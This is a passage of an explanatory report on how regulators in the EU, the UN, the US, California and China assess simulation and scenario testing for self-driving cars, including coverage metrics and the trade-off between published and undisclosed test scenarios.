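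The Commission's indicative target is at most one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, testing this target directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

### When a simulator counts as credible

Before the authority accepts simulated results, the manufacturer has to show what the simulator can do and where it stops being reliable. The European Commission requires a "simulation handbook" that records the software versions, the data behind the models, the known limitations and the training of the people who use them. The manufacturer must also:

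- check the code and estimate numerical errors;
- find out which inputs affect the results most;
- compare simulated results with physical tests;
- calculate how uncertainty in the inputs and models carries through to the result.

The regulation sets no general figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. Manufacturers choose a tolerance and justify it for the purpose of the test. If track tests show that the real car stops up to half a metre further on than the simulated one, a simulated run that ends 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian is not evidence that the real car would stop safely. The manufacturer therefore has to add a safety margin.

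If a simulator includes random events, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to replay a run exactly. Exact replay is a problem for CARLA, where identical runs can give different results. The same requirements apply to world models. NVIDIA's ranking experiment does not provide the required comparison with physical tests.

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and, within a month, cases in which the car drove outside its ODD or failed to reach a safe stop when necessary. It must also report each year on whether the car's performance on the road matches the assessment made before approval. If the two differ, the authority has a reason to question the simulations behind that assessment.

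These rules still apply mostly to small fleets. The EU's small-series scheme limits a manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for automated valet parking as a step towards lifting the limit for that use.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the same self-driving car rules under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

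The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The version for the 1998 agreement is a Global Technical Regulation, which manufacturers must follow only in countries that have brought it into their own law.

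The UN rules contain fewer fixed tests than the EU's. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Under the draft, authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

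The authority's assessor also runs confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Under a European Commission proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors can choose scenarios based on the ODD, the system's description and the safety case. They may include situations at the edge of the ODD or outside it, and may run the tests in simulation if the simulator is suitable. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors could also request evidence on scenarios the manufacturer had left out, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. This matters because a manufacturer's own scenarios may not cover problems it has overlooked.

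The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, supported adopting the draft but objected that it set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The group also considered the simulation rules too prescriptive, since they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Both objections can hold, because a manufacturer could have to document every detail of its simulator and still not know how many scenarios to run. In November, the forum received a guidance document on what evidence manufacturers should provide (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

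### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it later finds a defect. Those standards cover areas like brakes and crash protection, but not how well an automated system drives. A developer therefore needs no federal approval of its simulations, safety case or coverage before deployment, though it must report certain crashes afterwards.

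The UN vote did not change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must follow its own process before adopting the Global Technical Regulation, and may conclude that it cannot adopt it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case fits American law poorly, because federal standards must be objective and a safety case depends on the assessor's judgement. It raises the same objection to the draft's requirement to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", because there is no agreed way to measure that.

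In October, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN drafting group that listed possible chapters on safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and advanced testing methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The list covers several of the situations in which Waymo's cars failed, but it does not set requirements.

California requires companies to submit evidence before the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will give them a permit to deploy driverless cars. Under rules that took effect in 2018, applicants had to describe the ODD, summarise their testing and certify that they considered the vehicles safe. The rules let companies choose which scenarios to simulate.

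China was preparing a more specific standard when the UN rules passed. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will add detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their ODD. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft includes standardised test scenarios and that it was complete in June and awaiting approval.

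### Is a coverage percentage enough?

No regulator or standard discussed here would accept a coverage percentage as the whole case for a system.

| Rules or standard | Who judges the evidence | What is needed besides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The developer or an outside assessor | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO 34502 | The developer or an outside assessor | Test results at least as good as a careful driver's |
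| UL 4600 | An independent assessor | A complete safety case |
| EU 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Physical tests, an audit and a credible simulator |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | A national approval authority | A safety case, audited safety management and monitoring |
| US federal rules | Nobody before deployment | No approval exists, so not even coverage is required |
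| California permit | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | A description of the ODD, a summary of testing and a declaration of safety |

The EU regulation allows but does not require authorities to set minimum coverage thresholds when they assess test results. It does not specify what percentage to require or which conditions to count.

Foretellix, a company that sells coverage tools, goes further in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. It describes the UN regulation as the first to make manufacturers prove coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), with documented metrics and targets. Foretellix has a commercial interest in that reading, and Japan's co-chair described rules that put little emphasis on fixed pass marks. Even Foretellix treats coverage as a necessary part of the safety case that cannot replace the rest of it.

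### Fixed or undisclosed scenarios

Authorities also have to decide how much to reveal about their tests. If they publish a fixed set of scenarios, every manufacturer faces the same tests, so authorities can compare two cars or two versions of one system, and another laboratory can repeat a disputed test. Manufacturers also know what they have to achieve, which helps where the law requires objective standards.

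Developers can tune a system to a published test. Volkswagen did this deliberately with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. Engineers can also do it without meaning to cheat. If they fix every failure in a published set of 100 scenarios, the system will pass all 100, but the result is weak evidence of its failure rate in other situations.

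Passing 100 undisclosed scenarios, drawn at random from the ODD, is much better evidence. By the rule of three, the system's failure rate across such scenarios is probably below 3%. This evidence is reliable only if the authority limits or at least counts the attempts. A system that fails in 5% of scenarios has an 8% chance of passing 50 random ones. If its developer can try ten times with a new set each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to 55% without any improvement to the system.

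The EU combines the two approaches. The types of scenario are public, but the authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature, target and other parameters, and can add scenarios from the ODD. A manufacturer can therefore prepare for cut-ins without knowing which gap will be tested. The regulation also requires a record of the chosen parameters so that others can repeat the test. Once the manufacturer has seen that record, it can prepare for those specific cases, so the authority needs new ones for the next software version.
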